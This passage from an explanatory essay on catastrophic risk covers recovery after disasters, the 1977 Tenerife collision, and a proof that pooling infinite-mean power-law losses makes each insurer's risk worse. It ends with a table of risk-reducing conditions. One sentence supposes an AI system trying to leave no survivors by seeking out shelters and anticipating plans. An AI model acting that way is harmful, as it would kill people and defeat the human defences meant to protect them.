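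Recovery also makes correction possible. With a constant risk of 0.1% per century, the chance of extinction over 1,000 centuries is about 63%. If people completely remove the cause after the first catastrophe they survive, this danger can lead to extinction only if the first catastrophe becomes global and kills everyone. The probability of that is *g* × *e*, or 1%, so the total risk from this danger never exceeds 1%, however many centuries pass.

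The formula is easy to misuse because a catastrophe can weaken the layers meant to stop it. Suppose planners estimate *g* at 20% from ordinary emergencies, but the catastrophe cuts the communications they rely on and raises *g* to 60%. The real risk is then three times their estimate. For the same reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plans for a power cut on computers.

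The 1977 Tenerife collision is an example of one disaster weakening the defences against another. A terrorist attack at a different airport had forced planes to divert to Tenerife. Because of the congestion there, planes could not use the separate routes for taxiing and take-off that would normally have kept them apart.

Resilience is weakest against a person or AI system that is trying to leave no survivors, because they can look for shelters and anticipate plans. Resilience also costs money every year, even if nothing goes wrong. Stored food and spare hospital beds look wasteful until people need them, which makes them tempting to cut after a long safe period.

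### Pooling losses only when the mean is finite

Insurers can also pool their losses. This can keep any one member from being ruined if the tail is not too heavy, but it does not reduce the total harm.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that pooling does the opposite when losses have an infinite mean. Suppose that *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ are independent losses that follow the same power law, with minimum *m* and α of 1 or less. Let θ₁, …, θₙ be shares that add up to 1, with at least two of them above zero. Then, for every size *x* above *m*,

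P(θ₁*X*₁ + … + θₙ*X*ₙ > *x*) > P(*X*₁ > *x*).

The left side is the chance that a member of the pool pays more than *x*, and the right side is the same chance for a company that keeps its own loss.

The proof is short for two companies that split their losses equally, with α = 1 and a minimum loss of 1. Each company pays the average of the two losses. Since neither loss can be below 1, the average is at least *x* whenever either loss is at least 2*x* − 1. Each loss has a 1/(2*x* − 1) chance of being that large, so the chance that at least one of them is that large is

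2/(2*x* − 1) − 1/(2*x* − 1)² = (4*x* − 3)/(2*x* − 1)².

This is greater than 1/*x*, the chance that a single loss reaches *x*, because *x*(4*x* − 3) exceeds (2*x* − 1)² by *x* − 1. For example, if the minimum loss is $1 million, a company that keeps its own loss has a 10% chance of paying more than $10 million, while a company in the pool has about an 11.5% chance.

The result extends to α below 1 because raising a loss with α = 1 to the power 1/α gives a loss with exponent α. When two losses are each raised to this power, the average of the results is at least as large as the average of the original losses raised to the same power, so the pool is still worse.

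The theorem cannot hold for finite-mean losses unless they are all identical. Pooling doesn't change the mean of each company's payment, but if it made payments more likely to exceed every amount, the mean would rise. Sharing losses equally among 100 companies makes each about ten times less likely to pay a very large amount when α is 1.5, and about ten times more likely when α is 0.5.

Researchers knew of special cases much earlier. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) cites a 1965 result by Eugene Fama, and Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, mentions a 2002 proof for two losses with α = 0.5. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, showed that each step towards equal shares makes the risk worse. They also pointed out that the conclusion reverses for profits, so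 an investor whose possible gains have an infinite mean, as some studies suggest for new technologies, should spread the money over as many projects as possible.

Real losses have a cap and therefore a finite mean, but that does not always make pooling safe. Take two fire insurers with α = 0.5, a minimum loss of $1 million a month and a cap of $10 billion. If they share their losses equally, each one's chance of paying more than $1 billion in a month rises from 3.2% to 4.5%. The chance of paying more than $6 billion falls from 1.3% to less than 0.05%, because both companies would need a very large loss in the same month. In practice, whether pooling helps depends on how the cap compares with the members' reserves. Here it makes sense for an insurer that can survive a loss of $6 billion, but not for one that can survive only $1 billion.

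Even when α is well above 1, pooling can fail if the losses are not independent. Insurers in the same town who pool their losses get little protection against a fire that burns the whole town.

### Which premise each condition defeats

Most of these measures undermine one of Wentworth's premises. The ability to recover instead protects the people who have to do the correcting.

| Condition | Premise it defeats | Where it fails |
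|---|---|---|
| Cap the harm from one event | Most harm lies in unseen events (1), because the largest can no longer happen | The limit is not automatic, or one fault reaches every compartment |
| Grow no faster than correction | Most harm lies in unseen events (1), by keeping that harm from growing with use | α is close to 1, or early use is unlike later use |
| Fix classes of failure | Correction removes only causes already seen (2), and small and large failures have separate causes (3) | The next failure belongs to another class |
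| Detect the unfamiliar and fall back | Correction removes only causes already seen (2), because the fallback does not depend on the cause | The danger looks familiar, or there is no safe state |
| Estimate the tail in advance | Correction removes only causes already seen (2), because people can act on a forecast | Nobody tests for the behaviour, or the process changes beyond the data |
| Keep the ability to recover | None directly, but somebody survives to apply the lesson | The catastrophe disables the defences |
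| Pool losses with a finite mean | Most harm lies in unseen events (1), but only for each member, whose costs become more regular | The cap is far above the members' reserves, or one event hits them all |
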